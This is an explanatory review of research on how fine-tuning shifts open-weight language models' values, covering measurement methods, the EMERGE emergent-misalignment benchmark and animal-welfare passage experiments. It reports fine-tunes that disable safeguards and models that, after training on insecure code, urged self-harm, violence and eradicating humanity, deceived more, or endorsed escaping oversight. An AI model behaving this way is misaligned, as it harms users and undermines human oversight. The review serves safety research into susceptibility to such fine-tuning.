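# Why some open-weight models absorb value-shifting fine-tunes and others resist them

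## What it means for a model to absorb or resist a change of values

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on texts they choose. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change what the model writes about immigration, animal welfare or the law of gravity. The same texts can change the opinions one model expresses while barely affecting another's, and researchers do not agree on why.

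Developers want the safeguards in a released model to last, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them. Developers also want to give models good values, and whatever makes a model resist harmful changes may also make it harder to improve.

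Malleability is how much a model's expressed values or beliefs change under a given amount and kind of fine-tuning. Resistance is low malleability, and it means little without specifying the dataset and training recipe. A model that barely changes when trained on a hundred short passages may change a great deal when trained on forty thousand documents.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B,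 which has been through post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, SFT minimises −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Each training step makes the example's tokens slightly more likely.

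Preference optimisation usually follows, and it works from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Writing p for the model in training and q for the frozen copy, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability, relative to the copy, faster than the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model may stray from the copy.

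Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's weight in the update, called its advantage, is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them. GRPO can therefore strengthen a value only if the model already expresses it sometimes, whereas SFT can train the model on text it would almost never have written.

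Any of these methods can train all the weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Most academic experiments on changing values use LoRA because it takes fewer computing resources.

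Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on generated articles and reports that take a belief or value for granted, instead of on example conversations. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start from a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true, and have a language model write academic papers, news articles and textbook passages from that world. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train a LoRA adapter on the mixture. Without the web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model brings up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.

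### What counts as a value or a belief

Researchers mostly infer a model's values from its output, but they differ in which output they use. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) look at stances in free text. They ask a model 550 open questions on 11 topics, sample five answers to each, and have GPT-4o label every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They take the average over a topic as the model's value on that topic.

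A survey is quicker. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which makes models easy to compare. The scale is also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever an item asserts, so the study also collects open text.

A measure that needs no generated answer at all compares the probabilities of two ready-made completions. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, score each completion by its average log-probability per token:

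L(completion) = (1/n) Σ log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. The preference score is L(endorsed answer) − L(alternative), averaged over the test items. Dividing by n stops the shorter answer from winning merely by being short. Their 50 items concern animal welfare, and the two answers to each share most of their vocabulary, so that the score reflects the stance and not the model's familiarity with the subject. Because the model only has to assign probabilities, the method works on base models that cannot follow instructions. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B had a preference score of +0.774: on geometric average, each token of the pro-welfare answer was about 2.2 times as probable as a token of the alternative.

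Behaviour on unrelated prompts is furthest from the training data. Researchers use such prompts to test for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models on this kind of data and then test them for deception, sycophancy and six other behaviours, leaving out test items from the domain of the training data.

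For factual beliefs, Slocum and colleagues check whether the model repeats the claim, and also whether it uses the claim in tasks that never mention it and maintains it under argument and self-criticism. They then check whether the model's internal activations represent the claim like a true statement.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts. The values a model endorsed in the questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.32 with those behind its choices in the dilemmas. The correlation for human participants was 0.41, so the mismatch occurs in people too.

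Part of such a gap comes from how researchers ask the question. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they ranked them in concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had to pick a side in both settings, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models, because so few decisive choices remained. Forced choice records a preference even where the model has hardly any, so in fine-tuning research a slight push can flip many near-ties at once and look like a large change of values.

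Researchers have not agreed on the best format for measuring a model's values. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the dispute and contrasts earlier work that favoured free text with a comparison of ten models on the World Values Survey, in which the probability of whole answer sequences was the most robust probe. Probability scores also have a weakness, since a model can give one completion a much higher probability than another and never write either.

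Still, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. They also found base models more consistent than their fine-tuned counterparts. Across related questions on one topic, the base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent than the chat version. So in a comparison of a base model's shift with a chat model's, the base model's shift is measured more reliably.

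### The size of a shift

Models rarely start with the same values, so even the size of a change is debatable. Brazilek and Dunn found that both their base models already favoured the pro-welfare answer on 48 of 50 items, so fine-tuning could raise that count by at most two. They therefore relied on the preference score, which has no upper limit.

For behaviours measured as a rate, Domingues and colleagues divide the rise by the largest rise that was possible. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r' the rate after it, the headroom-normalised shift is

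(r' − r) / (1 − r)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the behaviour now appears every time it could. An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice:

| Invented model | Rate before | Rate after | Raw shift | Headroom-normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |

Model A changes more in raw terms and Model B changes more in normalised terms, so which model counts as more resistant depends on the formula. On a third scale, log-odds, A also changes more in this case (1.79 against 0.98 for B). None of the three scales is the single correct one. Normalising makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it magnifies small changes near the top of the range, where a move from 0.95 to 0.97 counts as 0.40. It also suits rises better than falls, since a drop from 0.80 to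 zero counts as −4.

Whether Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, counts as resistant depends on which behaviour is measured. Its average normalised shift was 0.079 over the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues tested, but 0.425 on deception alone. The models in that study already scored between 0.46 and 0.70 on deception before fine-tuning, which left little room to rise, so a normalised shift of 0.425 is a raw rise of roughly 0.13 to 0.23. Gemma-4-31B still moved far more on deception than on any other behaviour.

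### Four meanings of resistance

Researchers who agree on a measure can still mean four different things by resistance. Most commonly, they mean a small shift in values under a fixed training recipe. Every model gets the same data, learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and number of steps, and the model whose values change least is the most resistant.

Someone who wants to protect a released model cares more about how much training it takes to reach a given target. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only increase the work required. The amount of training and the size of the shift are separate measures, and they can rank models differently. One model might shift slightly early in training and then stop, while another shifts slowly but ends up much further from where it started, so a short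 run could make the first look less resistant and a long run the second. Bhatia and colleagues report both drift magnitude, the change in a stance's probability, and drift time, the fraction of the run that passes before the stance comes close to its highest or lowest point. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on real user conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the steps. Because drift time is a fraction of the run, it can't be used to compare the amount of training needed in runs of different lengths.

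A model may also reproduce the trained answers and change little elsewhere, which is poor spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found that the ideological shift shrank as the test questions became less similar in meaning to the training data, though it still affected a downstream test of gender bias. In a study by Slocum and colleagues, whether a model seemed to have absorbed or resisted a belief depended on the test. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this false law to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that asserted it.

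Finally, a shift's persistence is how much of it survives later, unrelated training. Even a large and well-spread shift may fade. Brazilek and Dunn cite an experiment in which developers gave a model a compassionate stance towards animals during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Ordinary training for helpfulness then measurably weakened that stance. The model was malleable both times, so a model that learns new values easily may not keep them.

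### Three explanations to tell apart

The most intuitive explanation for a model's resistance is a strong pretraining prior, meaning the tendencies it acquired in pretraining. A small fine-tuning dataset may not override something that the model learned many times over in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues found this pattern with facts: models absorbed plausible claims well, but their belief in claims that contradict basic world knowledge stayed brittle. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can matter even when the fine-tuning is identical. They trained models on documents about different statements of intended values, then gave them the same fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. A stronger version of the pretraining-prior explanation, called elasticity, is that a fine-tuned model tends to return towards its pretraining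 distribution.

A rival explanation is that resistance depends on the shape of the model's loss landscape, which is its loss across all possible settings of its weights. In some parts of the landscape, a small change to the weights changes the model's behaviour a great deal, while in others it changes almost nothing. Researchers often describe the local shape by its sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. If this explanation is right, a resistant model should resist most datasets, whatever they teach, whereas a prior should make it resist some claims and absorb others.

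A model may also seem resistant because the training recipe suits it badly. *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the right learning rate for LoRA at about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and adds that people who keep the full fine-tuning rate often conclude that LoRA works poorly. The same mistake could lead them to conclude that a model is hard to change. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that changing the adapter rank or initialisation can also make a previously optimal rate suboptimal. Domingues and colleagues suspect a different mismatch between recipe and model in Qwen3.8-27B, whose average shift was 0.001, because their adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

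The effects of the training recipe and the loss landscape are hard to separate, because the landscape affects which recipe works. *Learning Rate Matters* compared plain LoRA with nine variants on mathematics, code and other tasks. The methods worked best at different ranges of learning rates, but once each had a suitable rate, their peak performance differed by only one or two per cent. The paper attributes the different ranges to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the standard measure of sharpness. Although the tasks did not involve values, the same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. If the gap between two models closes when each is trained at a learning rate that suits it, the gap was due to the recipe.

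The three accounts offer different explanations for a result from Brazilek and Dunn's comparison of two models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and the larger Mistral 7B on sets of 100 short passages. Confident passages left Llama's preference score 0.192 higher than tentative ones did, but the difference for Mistral was only 0.013. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that the larger model has stronger priors. But they trained both models with the same learning rate and adapter settings, which may have suited Llama better. However, the effect of using passages about severe rather than mild harm was nearly the same in both models, at 0.103 for Llama and 0.110 for Mistral. If the recipe or the landscape had damped every change in Mistral, it should have damped this one too. This favours an explanation tied to content, but a comparison of only two models, which differ in family as well as size, cannot settle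 the matter.

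## Fine-tuning many released models on the same harmful data

To separate the effects of family and size, researchers need more than two models and training data that changes the behavior of all of them. Most have used data that causes emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Others have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice, and even with harmless-looking answers that express unpopular aesthetic tastes.

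To test susceptibility, researchers fine-tune each model on the same narrow data, ask it about other subjects, and measure how much more often it misbehaves than before. Harmful data suits this test because released assistants show some behaviours at nearly the same rate before fine-tuning. The eight assistants that Domingues and colleagues tested each endorsed power-seeking or escape from human oversight in at most 0.6% of their answers at that point.

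However, a model may score low on such a test either because it learned the harmful answers but gives them only on the subject of the training data, or because it learned almost nothing from the data.

### Eight models, thirteen datasets and one recipe

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to make such comparisons fair. They decided in advance to use the most recent instruction-tuned release with 4 to 70 billion parameters, as of September 2026, from each of the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They then added two older Qwen models and two older Gemma models to vary the size within a family. They left out mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, because LoRA works differently on them.

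The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on thirteen datasets. One contains insecure code, and the others contain wrong or harmful answers about medicine, law, finance, science, mathematics, education, careers or cars, misaligned political opinions, or evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Where a dataset came in overt and subtle versions, the researchers used the overt one. They required at least 4,000 examples so that a weak result would not simply reflect too little data.

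All the fine-tunes used the same settings: a rank-32 LoRA adapter, a learning rate of 0.00001, one pass through the data and one random seed. The adapter covered all the attention projections, which move information between tokens, and all the MLP projections, which process each token separately.

The test has 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each of eight behaviours, and the models answered each free-form prompt ten times. Two judge models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 on the behaviour and separately on coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. For each dataset, they also removed every prompt on a subject that appeared in the training data.

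They also trained a benign control for every harmful adapter. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers. The harmful adapters raised misaligned behaviour by a headroom-normalised average of 0.233, while the controls lowered it by 0.023. For most models, then, the content of the answers caused the shift, not further training itself.

### The ranking

| Model | Released | Average shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Capability (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
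|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | Dec 2025 | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2024 | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Apr 2025 | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Mar 2025 | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mar 2025 | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
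| Gemma-4-31B | Apr 2026 | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The shifts in this table are headroom-normalised and averaged over the datasets. The last two columns show the percentage-point changes in scores on standard capability tests and in the share of coherent answers.

Size does not explain the order. Ministral-3-14B moved most, and the largest model came second. Within families, Qwen3-8B moved slightly more than Qwen3-32B, while the two Gemma 3 models were statistically tied. Family explains little more, since the Qwen models range from 0.001 to 0.236, and one Llama and one Mistral model are too few to represent their families. The two newest models moved least, but Ministral-3-14B is the third-newest, so the results do not clearly show that newer post-training makes models more resistant.

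The models ranked fairly similarly across datasets. The correlation between two datasets' rankings averaged 0.80, although for mathematics and medicine it was only 0.33. The eight behaviours also tended to rise together. After Domingues and colleagues removed the differences between datasets, a single factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation. So these models differ mainly in how far they move in general. This pattern fits better with differences in loss landscapes, or with a fine-tuning recipe that suits some models more than others, than with priors about particular subjects, which would have produced more uneven results. A more general prior is still possible, because all thirteen datasets teach some kind of bad answer, and a general tendency against bad answers would produce the same pattern.

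Deception is the main exception to the common factor, and it shifted more than any other behaviour in nine of the thirteen datasets. Responses to requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons shifted least, and no model's average shift on them exceeded 0.176. The deception prompts pressure the model to deny a fact, which the judge is given. Gemma-4-31B already denied the fact 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so its normalised shift of 0.425 is a rise of only 12 percentage points. The two Gemma 3 models rose by about 35 points, compared with 27 for Ministral-3-14B, so they were the most malleable models in the study when measured by the rise in raw deception rate.

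These deception figures are less reliable than the others. The prompts come from MASK, a benchmark of role-played scenarios, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that such scenarios blur the line between deceiving and following instructions. A model that lies more often on MASK after fine-tuning may partly have become more willing to play its assigned role. The two judges also agreed only weakly with a human annotator about deception, scoring 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their averages over all behaviours were about 0.6.

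### Did Qwen3.8-27B resist, or did the adapter miss?

Qwen3.8-27B gave misaligned answers 13.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 13.7% afterwards. Domingues and colleagues rule out some simple explanations, since the adapters converged and were active during the test, and the number of scored answers was normal. They suggest the cause is the mismatch between adapter and architecture mentioned earlier. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model mixes information between tokens through a state-space mechanism, which carries a compressed running state through the text, instead of full attention. The adapters did not modify this mechanism, though they did modify the MLPs in all 64 layers.

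Qwen3.8-27B may therefore resist harmful training, or the adapter may have failed to reach the weights that matter. The paper's appendix helps to narrow this down by checking whether models picked up the behaviour they were trained on. It uses two datasets that teach hallucination and sycophancy, both of which EMERGE also measures. In six of the models, hallucination rose by between 0.48 and 0.995 and sycophancy by between 0.22 and 0.83. In Qwen3.8-27B, neither moved. The check is coarse, since it uses only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy, all on subjects absent from the training data. Still, the null result suggests that the model failed to learn the behaviours, rather than learning them and showing them only in limited contexts. The coherence results also support this, since training made six models noticeably less coherent but had hardly any effect of any kind on Qwen3.8-27B.

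Limited adapter coverage is a plausible cause, but it may not be the only one. According to Domingues and colleagues, earlier work that includes *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) produced emergent misalignment in several model families with a single rank-1 adapter, which is far smaller than a rank-32 adapter on 64 MLPs. Gemma-4-31B also barely learned the trained behaviours, with rises of 0.010 for hallucination and 0.053 for sycophancy, even though Domingues and colleagues report no gap in its coverage. The training recipe may have been too gentle for both models, or something in recent post-training may make models harder to change.

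Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, and it became misaligned. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. Its alignment score, out of 100, fell from 88.8 to 53.5 after training on insecure code but only to 83.5 after training on secure code. If these earlier models have the same mixture of layers as Qwen3.8-27B, hybrid layers alone do not protect a model from LoRA fine-tuning.

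But Costa and Vicente used a learning rate twenty times higher than EMERGE's for that run. EMERGE partly offsets this by scaling the adapter's output by 64/√32, or about 11.3, instead of the usual LoRA factor of 64/32, or 2. Using the same learning rate for every model can also be too high for some of them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) halved its learning rate for Llama and Phi-4 on insecure code because the default rate badly degraded their output.

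A few more runs would settle most of this. The simplest is to ask Qwen3.8-27B new questions on the subjects it trained on. If it answers them well, it did not absorb the data, and its score does not measure how far bad behaviour spreads. Researchers could then raise the learning rate until it gives bad answers on those subjects as often as Qwen3-32B does, and compare the two models on unrelated prompts. If Qwen3.8-27B still behaves well on those prompts, it confines what it learns to the subjects it trained on.

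Adapter coverage can be tested by extending the adapter to the untouched parts of the 48 layers and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. If coverage was the obstacle, this should produce misalignment. The reverse experiment would remove the attention adapters from three quarters of Qwen3-32B's layers. If the model's shift of 0.197 remained, missing attention adapters would not be enough to explain the null result. Full fine-tuning would update every weight, but it would also change the best learning rate, so it could not separate the two explanations by itself.

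### Other comparisons give different orders

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds, and had it complete 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored each completion from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

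Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B met that standard with both seeds. Three more models, including Llama-3.1-70B, met it with one seed, and seven met it with neither. The insecure version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than the secure one with the first seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 points worse with the second. Seed effects this large matter for EMERGE, which trained each model only once per dataset, although averaging over thirteen datasets should cancel some of the noise.

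In this comparison, larger models became more misaligned. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, counting GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that this correlation depends on the models above 200 billion. EMERGE includes no model that large, so both results could hold for the models tested. The largest open models are also mixtures of experts, which makes the effects of size and architecture hard to separate among them.

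The evidence on size is contradictory for models below 200 billion parameters. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) compared open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it found larger models somewhat less misaligned, but the correlation of −0.63 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on bad medical advice made Qwen3-32B misaligned in about 42% of answers and Qwen3-8B in at most 9%. In EMERGE, the same two models score nearly the same, with the smaller one slightly ahead.

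Whether a model looks resistant can depend on the fine-tuning data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all twelve models became significantly misaligned, including those that insecure code had not affected. This is partly because the test is weaker for the medical data, since many of the sentence completions concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of that data. EMERGE avoids this problem by removing prompts about the subject the model was trained on.

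The form of the training data affects how misaligned a model becomes, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small computer functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for help. Training on the code form produced 52.5% less misalignment, on average, than training on the advice form. Domingues and colleagues cite Dickson's finding that the measured rate of misalignment also depends heavily on the format in which a model responds. A model that rarely misbehaves after training on insecure code may therefore be reacting to the code format as much as to the harm.

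The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect from training on insecure code in models below 200 billion parameters. Yet Li and colleagues report misalignment after the same training in four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B). The four models' answers to prompts from real chatbot users averaged 27.7 on a 100-point harmfulness scale. This score has no benign control subtracted, so it may include damage that any fine-tuning would cause. Models also have more opportunity to give harmful answers to real requests than to short neutral sentences.

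How models rank also depends on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually came late. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet detectably misaligned. Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 with one seed but only up to step 12 with the other. If every run had stopped at step 8, neither model would have shown emergent misalignment, and both would have ranked level with models that never showed any.

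The order of model families is not consistent across these studies. EMERGE ranks Llama as more susceptible to misalignment than Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison, a large Qwen3 model became misaligned with both seeds and the largest Llama with only one. The difference between training on advice and training on code is more consistent than any difference between families.

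### Judges and thresholds

All of these results depend on how a language model scores the answers. Gupta and colleagues scored one fixed set of answers several times, changing only the judge and the treatment of answers that scored exactly at the cut-off. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two studies that score answers differently could therefore report a threefold difference between models that behave identically.

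The choice of questions has a similar effect. Betley and colleagues' best-known test has only eight questions, which they selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein note that GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on those eight but 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

EMERGE, which shares three authors with the earlier *Position*, answers several of these objections. Each judge's score is an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, so few answers should land exactly on the cut-off. Domingues and colleagues also recalculated the ranking under fifteen combinations of coherence and misalignment thresholds. The top two and bottom two models kept their places every time, and the only changes were swaps between neighbours in the middle, where scores were close. Both judges produced the same order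 of models. Testing the same adapters on the eight original questions also gave a similar order, with a correlation of 0.88.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) offers a similar defence from a different experiment, which counts the runs in which a later stage of training reduces misalignment. At each of five cut-offs between 20 and 40, more than 96% of the 75 runs showed the same direction of change.

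The objection is therefore strong against comparing percentages from different papers but weak against comparing models within one paper. However, judges can agree and still be wrong. The two EMERGE judges agreed with each other at 0.80 but with the human annotator at only about 0.6, which suggests that they share some errors. The human comparison also relies on a single annotator, who labelled 425 answers.

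### Damage that looks like misalignment

If fine-tuning makes a model worse at everything, the model will also give more bad answers. It will hallucinate more if it forgets facts, and if its original safety training weakens, it may produce harm without having taken on any new disposition. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of scatological answers, after which 5.9% and 4.5% of its coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* treats a model as dangerous once the rate passes 6%.

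Capability loss cannot account for most of the EMERGE ranking. Only Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B lost more than five percentage points on the capability tests, and Gemma-3-4B still ranked in the middle. For the four behaviours where a loss of knowledge could be mistaken for misalignment, the correlation between lost capability and the measured shift was never stronger than 0.27. Coherence also fell, and discarding incoherent answers leaves different sets of prompts before and after training. When Domingues and colleagues counted only the items they could score both times, the order of the results stayed the same.

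Ordinary capability tests can miss this kind of damage. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in any of the four models they trained on insecure code. But the coherence of Qwen3-235B's open-ended answers fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after training on insecure code and to 45.6 after training on secure code. Its alignment score fell from 93.1 to 61.0 with insecure code and to 82.1 with secure code, so about a third of the apparent misalignment also appeared after harmless training.

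DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the largest effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison, but Costa and Vicente excluded it from their main analysis. After they fine-tuned it on either secure or insecure code, it answered most ordinary questions with code. Its coherence score fell from 96.0 to 28.1 with secure code and to 7.4 with insecure code, and the judge could score only 18 of the insecure version's 240 answers. Its alignment score fell from 87.7 to 79.2 with secure code and to 55.0 with insecure code. Costa and Vicente concluded that the model is sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

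Differences in training length and controls may reconcile the two results. Schreiber and Goldstein updated the weights 43 times, with 128 examples in each update. Costa and Vicente used four examples per update, or about 1,500 updates for a dataset of 6,000. A model could remain coherent through the shorter run but become incoherent in the longer one. Schreiber and Goldstein also subtract the effect of training on secure code, so damage common to both kinds of training should largely cancel out of their figure. Their result is therefore better evidence that the content of the data matters for DeepSeek-V3.1. The exclusion shows that a drop in the model's score would mean little without a control.

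Ministral-3-14B may have a milder form of the same sensitivity. Training on secure code shifted it by 0.275, more than harmful data shifted Qwen3-8B on average. No other control in EMERGE produced a shift above 0.090. The result is harder to interpret because secure code is the only control whose prompts differ from those of its harmful counterpart. Subtracting this shift would lower Ministral's average by only about 0.02, since it affects one dataset of thirteen, and the model would still rank first by a wide margin.

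## Fine-tuning different models on moral stances, politics and false facts

Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice changes a model's values indirectly, because the training text never states a value. Other researchers fine-tune on text that openly expresses a moral view, a political opinion or a false claim. They can measure how much a model agrees with the text before fine-tuning, and so test whether a strong prior explains resistance.

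### Animal-welfare passages on two base models

Brazilek and Dunn wanted to know which features of advocacy writing change a model's stance. They built 1,000 pairs of passages about animals, each passage about 140 characters long. The two passages in a pair share a topic and differ in one of ten features, such as emotion words or moral vocabulary. In one pair, the first passage mentions a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and the second a "protocol" for doing so.

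For each feature, one copy of a model was trained on the 100 passages that have it and another copy on the 100 that lack it. Repeating this with five random seeds and two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, took 200 LoRA runs across all features. A feature's effect is the difference between the two copies' preference scores.

Before training, Mistral scored +0.594, below Llama's +0.774. Nine of the ten features had a significant effect on Llama and six on Mistral, and nine of the ten effects had the same direction in both models. But the five largest effects on Llama were smaller on Mistral, some nearly zero. Brazilek and Dunn suspect that Mistral has stronger priors, and they also suggest that 100 passages are barely enough to shift a model of its size.

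Their scores also show how far each copy ended up from its starting point:

| Feature | Llama, with feature | Llama, without | Llama gap | Mistral, with feature | Mistral, without | Mistral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −0.086 | −0.278 | 0.192 | +0.016 | +0.003 | 0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.117 | −0.057 | 0.174 | +0.159 | +0.086 | 0.073 |
| Evaluative words | +0.089 | −0.075 | 0.164 | +0.085 | +0.046 | 0.039 |
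| Severe harm | +0.055 | −0.048 | 0.103 | +0.052 | −0.058 | 0.110 |
| Hedging | −0.111 | +0.031 | −0.142 | −0.010 | +0.086 | −0.095 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that Mistral had stronger priors, if that means a stronger initial preference. Mistral's initial preference was the weaker of the two, although scores from models with different tokenisers are only roughly comparable. A strong prior could instead mean a preference that is hard to change, but that only restates the result.

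Mistral's score was also not hard to raise. Passages with moral vocabulary raised it by 0.159, more than they raised Llama's, and evaluative passages raised both scores about equally. Most of the difference between the models comes from the drops in Llama's score. Confident and tentative passages both weakened Llama's preference, tentative ones by 0.278, but neither moved Mistral's by more than 0.016.

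Llama finished below its starting score with 16 of the 20 training sets. Brazilek and Dunn's explanation is that training on any 100 short, similar passages narrows what the model writes and weakens the broad preference it acquired in pretraining. Llama's preference was strong to begin with, and most of the passages did little to reinforce it because they report a scene or a procedure without judging it. Many of the features that appear to strengthen a pro-welfare stance only reduced the loss. For example, training on passages with emotion words lowered Llama's score to 0.656, while training on their neutral counterparts lowered it to 0.485.

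Style may explain some of the erosion. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers in their test use slightly more declarative sentences and that the alternatives make more concessions. Training on tentative passages could make answers that make concessions more likely, regardless of their content.

A prior about animal welfare also does not easily explain why Mistral responded about seven times as strongly to hedging as to certainty. The two are nearly the same contrast, since both compare assertive with tentative writing. A recipe that was too weak for Mistral would not explain this either, because the effects of severe harm, present rather than past events, and concrete description were at least as large on Mistral as on Llama.

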